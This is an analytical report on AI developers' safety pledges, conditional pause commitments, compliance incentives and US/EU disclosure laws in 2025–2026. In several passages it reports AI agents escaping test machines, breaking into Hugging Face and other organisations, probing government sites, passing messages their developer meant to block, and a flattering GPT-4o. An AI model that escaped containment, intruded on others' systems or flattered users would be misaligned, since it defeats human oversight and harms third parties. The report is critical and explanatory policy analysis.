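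The department may have judged that an image tool on a social network had no bearing on military work. It could reasonably buy a capable model and switch off the parts it didn't need. But the purchase gave xAI money and a respectable customer in the worst week of the scandal, and a buyer that large could have asked for changes to the public product.

The department used its buying power to demand fewer restrictions from Anthropic. Anthropic's terms prohibited using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, but the department wanted the right to use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused, and at the end of February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, while Hegseth moved to label the company a risk to the military supply chain. Anthropic sued, and the courts issued mixed interim rulings that spring.

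The department argued that elected officials and the law should decide how the armed forces use their tools, and that a private supplier shouldn't be able to veto a lawful operation. Anthropic thought current models weren't reliable enough for weapons that act without human control, and that surveillance law hadn't caught up with what AI can do. One can agree with the department about who should decide and still think a supplier may decline to sell for some uses.

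These limits concern how a customer uses a model, and the dispute did not involve fake sexual images. But the department's standard, any lawful use, is close to the limit xAI sets for its own users. xAI accepted the department's terms for classified work that February, Axios reported. OpenAI also reached an agreement, which it said kept limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. xAI's policy had led to investigations in Britain, California and the EU but did not prevent it from selling to the Pentagon, while Anthropic put its government business at risk by refusing to loosen two restrictions.

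## Pause pledges that depend on what competitors do

In 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. On 24 February 2026, during its dispute with the Pentagon, it limited that promise to cases where it is well ahead of its competitors or they have strong safeguards too.

Anthropic still says that every leading developer should have such safeguards, and it publishes a table of what they would involve, but it won't pause alone. OpenAI reserved a similar freedom in April 2025. Both companies know why the practice exists, so if they use this freedom, they will be choosing not to follow it. Their stated reason is unusual because they accept the practice but argue that it may do little good unless others follow it too.

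### What Anthropic promised before 2026

Anthropic (2023) made the original pledge in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on those for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, and attached safeguards to each. Anthropic said it would "pause the scaling" or delay the release of stronger models if its ability to build them exceeded its ability to protect them. In its announcement, Anthropic acknowledged that this could mean temporarily stopping training.

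Anthropic said in a footnote that it would ignore other companies' language models when judging how much danger its own models added, so a rival's dangerous model would not make it acceptable for Anthropic to have one. The aim was to avoid a "race to the bottom".

By May 2025 the pledge had become more precise and less absolute. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) said that if a model needed stronger security than the company had in place, Anthropic would pause training of equally capable models until the security was ready. As a last resort, it would withdraw a model from use or delete its weights. But a footnote let Anthropic lower its requirements if a rival reached the same danger threshold without equivalent protection, since Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. In that case, it would have to admit the overall level of risk and press the US government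 to regulate.

The 2026 change was therefore less abrupt than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post by someone who had pushed for the change, argues that Anthropic had always warned it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The post concedes that people could easily think the company had committed to pausing even if others didn't, and that this was Anthropic's fault. The 2025 footnote supports the argument, but the 2023 footnote is evidence against it. Still, before 2026 Anthropic's rule was to pause unless a rival's conduct justified an exception, which it might. The new policy requires a pause only in particular situations.

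### The condition about Anthropic's lead

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The duty to delay applies only to "highly capable" models. In February that meant a model able to compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Even then, the duty depends on competitors:

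| Where competitors stand | What Anthropic has promised |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have a highly capable model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument | To delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs |
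| A competitor is close, and its safeguards are weak or unknown | No duty to delay |

The last row follows from the other two, though Anthropic doesn't spell it out. (It also promises a "significant effort" to match any rival's better safeguard that it could adopt at similar cost, but not to delay anything meanwhile.)

The lead matters because a developer far ahead can stop for a while without a careless competitor overtaking it. Once a competitor gets close, the duty to pause ends, even if the model is as dangerous as before. Anthropic doesn't say how many months make a lead significant, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. Since the duty requires clear or strong evidence about other companies' unreleased work, Anthropic will usually be free to continue when it is in doubt.

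In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the table does not cover. This is a welcome statement of intent, but Anthropic could honour it by considering a pause and deciding against one.

Some promises remain unconditional. Anthropic still promises to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and to keep its protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as they are now.

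### OpenAI's clause on competitors

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "more protective", presumably meaning more protective than the other developer's.

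OpenAI's exception is narrower than Anthropic's in one respect. OpenAI's requirements stand until a competitor has released a system, whereas Anthropic's duty to delay can lapse when a competitor is only close to building one. But OpenAI's clause could weaken the safeguards themselves, while Anthropic has promised to keep some of its safeguards whatever others do.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. The obvious fear is that developers will keep weakening their safeguards, each citing another's cuts. If "more protective" means what it seems to mean, the clause prevents the worst version of this, because OpenAI could lower its safeguards towards the level of the least careful developer but not below it. The test of overall risk is less reassuring, because a second dangerous system may add little risk once one is already available, as defenders of open-weight releases also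 argue.

### Twelve safety frameworks compared

Other developers, like OpenAI and Anthropic, leave themselves discretion in their safety commitments. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the frameworks that twelve companies had published after the Seoul summit. They adapted 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and sorted them into four equally weighted groups: finding risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the company. One researcher scored the first three groups from 0% to 100%, another scored governance the same way, and two more then checked the results. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases like "we may consider".

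| Company | Overall score | Governance score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% |

The scores are low partly because the standard is based on practices that older industries had decades to develop. But most of the companies could have promised much more without inventing anything. A company that copied the best existing answer to each criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median of 18%.

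Like the scores for the White House commitments, these scores measure what companies have published, so a company that ignored its own framework could still do well. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, had also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Anthropic's score is for the 2025 version of its policy, so it doesn't reflect the weaker pause pledge.

Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used discretionary wording in their pause pledges and left it unclear who would make the final decision. Several companies measured their own risk relative to competitors, which the researchers warn could let the companies' standards weaken together.

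They also found commitments that developers had weakened without a clear justification. xAI's draft framework set specific limits on dangerous capabilities, but the final version of August 2025 left them out. Grok 4, released the month before, had exceeded the draft's limits on cyber tests. It looks as if xAI removed the limits because Grok 4 had exceeded them, though it may simply have decided that they were badly chosen. If a developer publishes its reason for such a change, outsiders can at least dispute it.

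In a milder example, Anthropic promised in 2023 to define the tests for each safety level before training models at the level below. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company might have abandoned an early promise about the fourth level. The outlet later clarified that a marked-up copy of the policy discussed the changes, although the version-history page didn't highlight them. Anthropic also explained in the policy's changelog, where few people would look, that such a promise would add needless complexity.

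### A worked example of a pledge that fails

Suppose two developers have each promised to pause until their safeguards are ready. The numbers below are invented and show how good each outcome is for the developer choosing a row, with the rival's result in brackets.

| | Rival keeps the pledge | Rival drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the pledge | 4 (4) | 0 (3) |
| Drop it | 3 (0) | 2 (2) |

Both do best if both keep the pledge, so neither has a reason to cheat on a rival it trusts. The difficulty is that a developer that pauses alone gets nothing. If *p* is the chance that the rival keeps its pledge, the expected results are:

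Keep: 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*

Drop: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Keeping the pledge is at least as good as dropping it when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, which means *p* ≥ 2/3. A developer that is only 60% sure its rival will keep the pledge will drop its own, even though it would prefer that both kept it.

A pledge is much harder to sustain with more rivals. Suppose there are five, the pledge works only if all of them keep it, and each independently keeps it with probability 0.9. The chance that all five keep it is then 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Keeping the pledge is worth about 2.36 and dropping it about 2.59, so the pledge fails even though each rival is quite reliable. Each would have to keep it with a probability of about 0.92 for the pledge to hold.

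Real developers watch one another, so their decisions are not independent. If the five tended to make the same choice, the chance that all kept the pledge could be as high as 0.9, which would be enough.

The result also depends on giving pausing alone a value of zero. If pausing alone were worth 1, because it won some public trust or prompted a government to act, keeping the pledge would be worth 1 + 3*p*. Keeping it would then be worthwhile whenever *p* was at least 1/2, so 0.59 would be enough. Much of the disagreement over Anthropic's policy is about how bad it is to pause alone.

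### Whether pausing alone does any good

Anthropic thinks it could be very bad for one developer to pause while others carried on without strong safeguards, because the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* identifies this as the company's main justification for making its pause pledge depend on what competitors do. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

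The argument is persuasive for a long pause in a close race. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the standard it may fail to meet, since a company that only wanted an excuse could have lowered the standard too. But the argument assumes that the developer staying in the race is more careful than the others. Every leading developer can believe this about itself, and if they all do, none of them will pause. A developer that drops its safeguards to keep up also becomes less careful, which weakens the case for having it in the lead.

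Critics can fairly object that the condition would excuse almost any retreat. In a close race, at least one nearby competitor will nearly always have doubtful safeguards, and Anthropic judges for itself whether one does. The appendix on competitors does not provide for an outsider to check that judgement. Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it gave up the stricter promise before any rival had forced it to.

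The timing partly supports the critics. Two weeks before the new policy took effect, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached a threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Under the old policy, crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to explain in writing how it had reduced the risks from misaligned models. This would have taken little extra work, since Anthropic had already published a report on sabotage risks for Opus 4.6. But the next threshold would have required security strong enough to stop states from stealing the model's weights. One could conclude that Anthropic weakened the policy as its more demanding requirements came closer.

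The same admission also supports the defence of conditional pledges. If a company must stop whenever a model crosses a vague line, its testers will be under pressure to find that the model falls just short. An honest conditional promise may be better than a strict one that staff learn to interpret generously. The condition can also add to Anthropic's duties, because if all its close competitors adopted strong safeguards, Anthropic would have to match them or wait. California's law, which fines developers for breaking their own frameworks, may give them another reason to promise less.

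### The pauses of 2026

After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its work without waiting for competitors. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares the company's latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says its largest planned run of such training stayed on hold until 28 August.

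Anthropic, whose models had broken into other organisations, paused more selectively. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had halted outside cyber tests and stopped training in its riskier environments for several weeks.

In late September, after further incidents with its agents, OpenAI said it would pause other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models. The Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) added that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests.

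OpenAI was thus doing roughly what Anthropic had promised in 2023, by making its return to training depend on safeguards. It did so while Anthropic was launching a new model, Claude Opus 5.5. The August pause doesn't seem to have set OpenAI back much either, since it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its flagship, six days after the last hold ended.

This counts against the strongest form of Anthropic's defence, that pausing alone would harm a developer too much. But the August pauses lasted only weeks, and OpenAI had its own reasons to stop. Its models had attacked another company, and officials were investigating. Suppose such trouble lowers both outcomes in the bottom row of the example by 2 points. Carrying on is then worth *p*, while pausing is still worth 4*p*, so pausing is never worse, whatever the rival is likely to do.

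A better test would be a long and expensive pause over a danger that had appeared only in testing. The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest because OpenAI acted on internal tests, but the company had also just been through several public embarrassments.

The pauses are also weak evidence against the critics, because neither company treated a rival's progress as reason enough to continue. But they hardly tested Anthropic's new condition. Its August measures look more like a use of its general freedom to pause than something its table of duties required, since those duties begin only with highly capable models.

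### Amodei's call for coordination

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic unilaterally committed only to the evaluators. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with the aim and promised to match that commitment. Musk posted "Dario is right" without committing xAI to anything.

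Amodei's proposal is consistent with the February policy, since Anthropic promised what it could do alone and asked for agreement on the rest. The evaluators could also make agreement easier. A conditional pledge works only if each developer can tell whether the others are keeping theirs. In the example, evidence that raised *p* from 0.6 to 0.7 would be enough for a developer to keep its pledge. But evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI can't see what happens at Meta or in China.

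In ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model on its own. The summer's pauses give his view some support, because developers did stop without an agreement. His view is much less convincing for a delay long enough for a company to fall behind its competitors, which is the case Anthropic's condition was written for.

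An agreement on pace would also face legal trouble, because when competitors promise each other to develop products more slowly, they come close to the coordination that competition law forbids. Developers might need a government's approval to attempt such an agreement, and Trump said in late September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Its provisions include internal controls and an external auditor (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). If the auditors published enough, they could give developers some of the evidence about one another that a conditional pledge needs, and they would cover more companies than Amodei's evaluators would. But the accord is not legally enforceable, so a developer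 deciding whether to pause would still have to guess whether its rivals would keep their word.

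## Which remedy fits which failure

Fear of careless rivals was only one reason AI developers departed from safety norms in 2025 and 2026. The table lists the main cases, with the most likely reason for each.

| Case | What the developer knew | Why it departed from the norm | What others tried | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular's tests for Anthropic and others | That such tests should run offline, but not that these were online | Failed to learn: nobody checked | OpenAI's public notice, then Anthropic's warning to Irregular | Irregular fixed the fault within about three days |
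| OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face | Some staff had seen agents get online, but the news didn't reach the leaders handling a later incident | Mostly failed to learn, then ran a risk it had underestimated | Disclosure, an outside investigation, official inquiries | Pauses in training, a plan for central incident handling |
| Google's silence about its own break-ins | That rivals had published theirs | Declined to follow | A press report | Google confirmed the case |
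| OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o | The research on flattery, but not how bad this update was | Failed to learn: it had no launch test | Users' complaints | Withdrawal within days, a test by August |
| DeepSeek's V4 Pro | That its earlier R1 was weak without a filter | Probably gave safety a low priority | Outside tests | A later model refused more, for unknown reasons |
| Nous Research's Hermes 4 | What refusals are for | Disagreed | Little beyond argument | Nothing known |
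| Meta's romantic chat with minors | Its safety staff had asked for parental controls | Declined, from mixed motives | Exposure, attorneys general, a lawsuit | Meta dropped the written rule, then closed its characters to teenagers |
| Grok's praise of Hitler | That a line in the prompt could spoil its answers | Failed to learn to test such changes | Public outcry | xAI removed the instructions and says it added tests |
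| Grok 4 without a system card | The norm, which xAI had signed up to | Declined, probably to avoid a delay | Criticism, mostly from rivals | A card after six weeks, and cards for later models |
| Grok's sexual images of adults | Users had complained publicly for months | Declined, for gain and perhaps on principle | Bans, investigations, laws, lawsuits | Limits on X within weeks, and on the app in some countries |
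| Anthropic's narrower pause pledge | Why developers should pause | Feared that rivals would carry on | Criticism | Anthropic still won't promise to pause alone |

Developers that had never learned a safety lesson usually changed course soon after someone showed them the problem. Those that had rejected a safety norm mostly changed when refusing to follow it began to hurt them, and they often did no more than they had to.

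The pattern looks neater than it should, because each verdict was based partly on how the company behaved after the harm. Companies also rarely received information without other pressure to act. OpenAI heard about GPT-4o's flattery from users who were complaining in public, so nobody knows how it would have responded to a private warning. Irregular comes closest to an example of a company acting on information alone, since it acted on a private warning, but it also had clients to keep.

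### What would make a developer adopt a safeguard

Kagan and Scholz's "amoral calculator" compares the gain from breaking a rule with the expected penalty. Economists who study pollution start from the same idea. In the simplest version, from Heyes's *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (2000), a firm complies if compliance costs no more than the chance of an inspection multiplied by the fine.

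AI developers need two more terms, because a safeguard can drive customers away and the lack of one can damage a company's name. A developer then adopts a safeguard when

*c* + *g* ≤ *pF* + *R*

Here *c* is the cost of the safeguard, *g* is the revenue the developer loses by adopting it, *p* is the chance of a penalty for not adopting it, *F* is the size of that penalty, and *R* is the reputational loss the developer avoids by adopting it.

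Two invented firms each face a penalty of 300 and a 30% chance of having to pay it, so *pF* is 90 (all amounts are in millions of dollars). Neither has any reputation at stake, so *R* is zero.

The uninformed firm could install the safeguard for 20 without losing revenue. Because it has never heard of the danger, it thinks its chance of a penalty is about 3%. That makes *pF* only 10, less than the safeguard's cost, so it goes without. Once somebody convinces it that *pF* is really 90, it pays the 20, and no regulator has to raise the fine or catch anyone.

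The refusing firm already knows that *pF* is 90. The safeguard would cost it 20 as well, plus 180 in revenue from customers who want what the safeguard blocks. Since 200 is more than 90, it refuses, and a warning makes no difference. A regulator would have to raise *p* to at least 200 ÷ 300 (about 0.67), or raise the penalty to about 667 with *p* unchanged.

Exposure works through *R*. If the refusing firm had hidden its policy and a news story would damage its reputation by 110, the right-hand side would come to 200 and the firm would adopt the safeguard without any change in the law. Reuters' questions affected Meta's written rule in roughly this way. For a firm that markets itself as refusing safeguards, *R* is negative, because adopting one would lose it the goodwill of its admirers (beyond the sales already counted in *g*). With *R* at −30 and a penalty of 300, *p* has to reach about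 0.77 for the firm to adopt the safeguard. If *R* is below −100, even a certain penalty of 300 is not enough.

The revenue term, *g*, can also change. Much of it may come from customers who would leave for a rival without the safeguard. If a law required every rival to adopt the safeguard and *g* fell from 180 to 60, adopting it would cost a total of 80, and the refusing firm would comply even if the fine and the chance of paying it stayed the same. Anthropic's argument about pausing has the same form. A penalty on Anthropic alone would not solve that problem, because its rivals would still be unbound.

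Better information doesn't always make developers safer. A firm that believed *pF* was 90 would drop the safeguard if it learned that *pF* was really 10. Other developers could conclude that *p* is small after seeing Ofcom spend nine months on Grok's fake images without reaching a decision.

The condition is only a rough guide, since nobody can measure *R* in advance. The executives in Braithwaite and Makkai's nursing-home study seemed to take little notice of the size of penalties. Heyes notes that legal caps, political reluctance to impose huge fines, and a firm's ability to pay all limit *F*. He cites evidence that large American companies have put their riskiest activities into subsidiaries with few assets, which limits what a court can collect.

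In the models Heyes surveys, the level of the penalty affects whether a firm breaks a rule at all, and how far it then goes depends on the extra penalty for each further step. A flat fine for releasing an image tool without filters would give its maker no reason to limit the tool afterwards. Minnesota's penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful use would give it a reason, because each further use could add to the total.

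### Starting with advice and escalating

A regulator seldom knows a firm's costs or beliefs, so it can't simply work out which remedy to use. In their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed that the regulator start with persuasion, then move through warnings, civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of the firm's licence and finally revocation. It moves to a harsher step only when the firm fails to cooperate, and returns to milder ones when the firm cooperates again. They drew these steps as a pyramid because they expected most cases to end near the bottom.

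One advantage of this approach is that a firm's response to advice shows which failure it has. A firm that didn't know about a danger will probably act on the advice and never face the higher levels of enforcement, while one that had rejected the lesson carries on as before. Baldwin and Black add that later versions of the approach require the regulator to explain its disapproval and treat the firm with respect throughout.

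Ayres and Braithwaite described a similar escalation for whole industries. A government first lets an industry regulate itself. If that fails, it moves to "enforced self-regulation", in which firms write their own rules and the state enforces them. It then issues direct commands, first with punishments that officials may choose to impose and finally with mandatory ones. American AI policy has moved through part of this sequence in about three years. The White House commitments of 2023 were self-regulation. California's law is enforced self-regulation, because it makes large developers publish a safety framework and penalises them for breaking it. Minnesota's law against tools that digitally undress people in images is a direct command.

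Baldwin and Black collect several objections to escalating enforcement one step at a time. One is that a regulator may have to start near the top of the scale when a risk is potentially catastrophic, because it might not get a second chance. This is especially true of open-weight models. If a developer releases a model that helps people make biological weapons, thousands of people will have downloaded the weights by the time the regulator has sent a letter and then a warning.

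Starting with persuasion and escalating from there also wastes time on firms known to resist advice. By January 2026 regulators had good reason to skip persuasion with xAI over sexual images, since months of complaints had not changed its behavior. However, the same company began publishing system cards after little more than criticism. A regulator that began with a fine on every issue would have used far more force than it needed to get xAI to publish a card. It makes more sense to choose the starting point for each issue than for each company.

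Returning to milder enforcement is also difficult. A firm that has just fought a regulator in court may not want to take its advice, and Baldwin and Black note that a constant threat of punishment can make cooperation at the mildest level of enforcement less than voluntary. Competitors and industry culture may also influence a firm far more than any regulator does.

Defenders of gradual escalation answer that persuasion should still come first wherever possible, because firms comply more willingly with a regulator they think is fair. This is a good reason to start with persuasion for most faults, but not when the harm would be irreversible. In *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, Mascini (2013) reports that regulators have struggled to escalate gradually in practice. He suggests that inspectors liked the pyramid partly because it justified the professional freedom they already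 wanted.

Regulators in the United States can't use the sanction at the top of the pyramid, revoking a licence, because AI developers there don't have licences. The nearest equivalent is registration. New York forbids large developers to operate their most powerful models in the state without filing a disclosure statement, and Illinois passed a similar rule. The version of the Illinois bill that the state senate passed set the penalty for failing to file at $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. A company that spends billions on computing could ignore a penalty of that size. Indonesia and Malaysia came closer to suspending a licence when they blocked Grok.

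### The same dispute over treaties

Scholars of international relations have argued over whether governments break treaties because they can't keep them or because they don't want to. In *On compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) held that a breach is very often not a deliberate decision to gain an advantage, because the treaty may be unclear or the government may lack the money or officials to carry it out. People who take this view prefer help to punishment, and they recommend clearer rules, technical and financial assistance, and enough openness for each party to see what the others are doing. Chayes and Chayes started from the assumption that governments generally tend to comply, which they called useful but impossible to prove or disprove by counting violations.

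Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that governments comply so well because they mostly sign treaties that require little of them. They compared this to a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts. She finds that orchestras that rehearse less don't make more mistakes and concludes that rehearsals are useless, but those orchestras have switched to easier music.

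To show why more demanding treaties need enforcement, Downs and colleagues modelled two countries that start with tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them. If one country cheats, the other abandons the agreement for a number of periods. The threat of two periods is enough to deter cheating on a cut of 5%. As the agreed cut grows, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of cooperating, so the punishment has to last longer. Even the threat of abandoning the agreement for ever can't deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37%. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the need for stronger punishments in deeper agreements is more general.

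The White House commitments fit this argument quite well, since the signatories did better at publicising their models than at securing them. But some promises were vague or ill suited to the companies, as Chayes and Chayes would have expected, and the scores can't distinguish between the two explanations.

New York's legislators openly built on existing practice. They wrote in the findings of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them gave consistent and sufficient information. A duty of this kind requires little of the leading companies, so a modest fine may be enough to make them comply. If Downs and colleagues are right, good compliance with such a law will be weak evidence that developers would obey one that made them give up a profitable feature or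 slow down.

Tallberg (2002), in *Paths to Compliance*, studied how the European Union gets its member governments to follow its rules. He found that some governments broke the rules to avoid the cost of adjusting, while others lacked the laws or officials they needed to comply. The Union helps pay for some of the adjustment, gives new members extra time, trains officials and publishes guidance on unclear rules. It also monitors governments, takes violators to court and can impose sanctions as a last resort. Tallberg judged this mixture exceedingly effective against the violations that the Union detects. After comparing it with treaties on trade, the environment and human rights, he concluded that help and sanctions work best together.

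The deterrence condition suggests why. Help lowers *c* and corrects a mistaken belief about *pF*, while sanctions raise *pF*. Help also makes sanctions easier to justify, because a firm that was given a working filter and six months to install it can't claim it didn't know how to comply. Ofcom followed this pattern on a small scale when it dealt with X over age checks, offering advice first and keeping a fine as a possibility.

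Tallberg's evidence comes from comparing cases involving governments, so it applies only loosely to companies. Member states help write the European Union's rules and receive money from it. DeepSeek has no such ties to American or European regulators and may not care about their help. The combination looks more promising for a small developer that lacks safety staff and wants to sell in the regulator's country.

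### When liability discourages learning

Help and punishment can also conflict. Many laws punish a knowing violation more severely than an ignorant one. Virginia, for example, is seeking $2,500 from xAI for each wilful violation. The distinction is fair to people who make honest mistakes, but it also gives a company a reason not to find out whether it is breaking the law.

Suppose the penalty for a harmful fault is 100 if the developer didn't know about it and 300 if it did, again in millions of dollars, and the chance of paying is 30% in either case. The developer suspects it has a fault that would cost 200 to repair. If it doesn't look, it expects to pay 30. If it looks and finds the fault, it can repair it for 200 or carry on and expect to pay 90. Even a free search that found the fault would therefore leave it at least 60 worse off.

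If the repair cost only 20, looking would be cheaper, since 20 is less than 30. The perverse incentive appears when a developer faces an expensive repair, such as retraining a model or dropping a popular product. The nursing homes that avoided professional meetings behaved similarly, though they did so out of embarrassment rather than to avoid an expense.

One solution is to penalise developers as heavily for failing to look as for knowingly breaking the rules. Courts can do something like this by asking what a competent developer ought to have known. If the penalty were 300 either way, a developer that stayed ignorant would save only the cost of the search. But the law would then treat a careless company like a defiant one, and the nursing-home research suggests that stigmatising a careless company could backfire.

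Another remedy is a discount for firms that report their own violations. Heyes describes the standard argument, which Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell published in 1994. Under the figures for the two invented firms, a developer that hides a violation expects to pay 90. If the state always charges 85 to a developer that confesses, confessing is slightly cheaper than hiding the violation. Deterrence falls only slightly, and the regulator no longer has to find those violations itself. A risk-averse developer will also value the certainty.

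The discount is more attractive than complete immunity, which would let a developer cause harm without penalty as long as it reported the harm. However, the discount rewards a company more for reporting problems it knows about than for looking for others. Anthropic, for example, could not have reported in April break-ins that it didn't discover until July.

A developer that warns its competitors runs the same legal risk, and the competitors get most of the benefit. A private channel between developers doesn't remove this risk if a court can later order them to hand over the messages.

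Heavier penalties can also make firms harder to inspect. Heyes had earlier modelled companies that spend money on what he called "uninspectability", for instance by adding harmless areas to a plant so that an inspector is less likely to find the illegal one. In that model, more frequent inspections or heavier penalties can increase pollution because they increase the reward for hiding it, while more thorough inspections reduce hiding. He therefore recommended fewer but more thorough inspections.

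An AI developer could hide problems more easily than a factory could. It could delete test records early, discuss risks only by telephone, or stop saving the reasoning that its models write as they work. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in relied on more than a thousand such records. There is no evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic has destroyed any, and both published more than the law seems to have required. But a large fine based on those records would give other companies a reason to keep fewer.

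Companies can also spend on lawyers. Heyes describes a model by Kambhu in which a firm already in violation can pay to have its penalty reduced. In that model, a stricter standard makes this spending more worthwhile, and the firm does less to reduce the harm, though this result depends on the model's assumptions. xAI responded to Minnesota's law both by suing the state and by promising to disable image editing there.

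### What the disclosure and audit laws would have changed

Lawmakers in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have tried to make developers disclose information about dangers. Their laws apply mainly to companies that build the most powerful models. The three states' laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and put most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so Nous Research is almost certainly too small to be covered by them.

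| | EU AI Act | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | In stages from 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Without undue delay | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Largest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

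The Illinois deadline and audit date come from the state senate's version of the bill. In the three states, developers have only 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

#### Reports that stay confidential

All three states exempt incident reports from public-records requests. This protects a developer from publicity and makes it harder for a plaintiff to obtain the report, but it doesn't give the developer immunity. Under New York's law, the office that receives a report must consider passing it to the attorney general, who can sue for penalties. The law also leaves the developer's duties under other laws in force. California lets officials share reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The Illinois senate's version sends each report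 directly to both the attorney general and the state's emergency agency.

Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, think New York weakened the threat by letting a developer that reports an incident point to what other parties controlled. That could help a company whose contractor made the mistake, but it would not help OpenAI in the Hugging Face case, because the test machines were OpenAI's own.

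The larger weakness is the definition of an incident, and New York and the Illinois senate used the same one. Developers must report a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. They must also report death or injury after somebody steals a model's weights or a developer loses control of a model. Finally, they must report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

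Most of the 2026 break-ins would fall outside this definition. No one is known to have been hurt, and no reported damage came near $1 billion. Anthropic had told its models that they were offline, so they weren't deceiving Anthropic when they attacked what they found. OpenAI's agents come closer to meeting the definition, because they escaped through software flaws and exchanged messages that OpenAI had meant to prevent, but a lawyer could argue that exploiting a flaw is not deception. The flattery, the romantic chat and the sexual images are clearly outside the definition.

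The EU's definition is broader in some ways because it includes serious harm to property and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice under the Act also gives developers that sign it five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. Hugging Face would fit that description well, though it is less clear how far the Act itself covers a model not yet on the market.

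A report under the state laws would also do little to help competitors. New York's office will publish its first yearly summary in January 2028, and Illinois would follow a year later under the senate's version. Both must remove names and combine the incidents. Such summaries could show that escapes from test machines are becoming common, but they would be far too slow and too general to make a developer check its own machines promptly. OpenAI's short public notice led a developer to do that within two days. To prevent repeated accidents, a regulator would need to send a technical warning to every developer and testing contractor within days, without naming the company that reported the fault.

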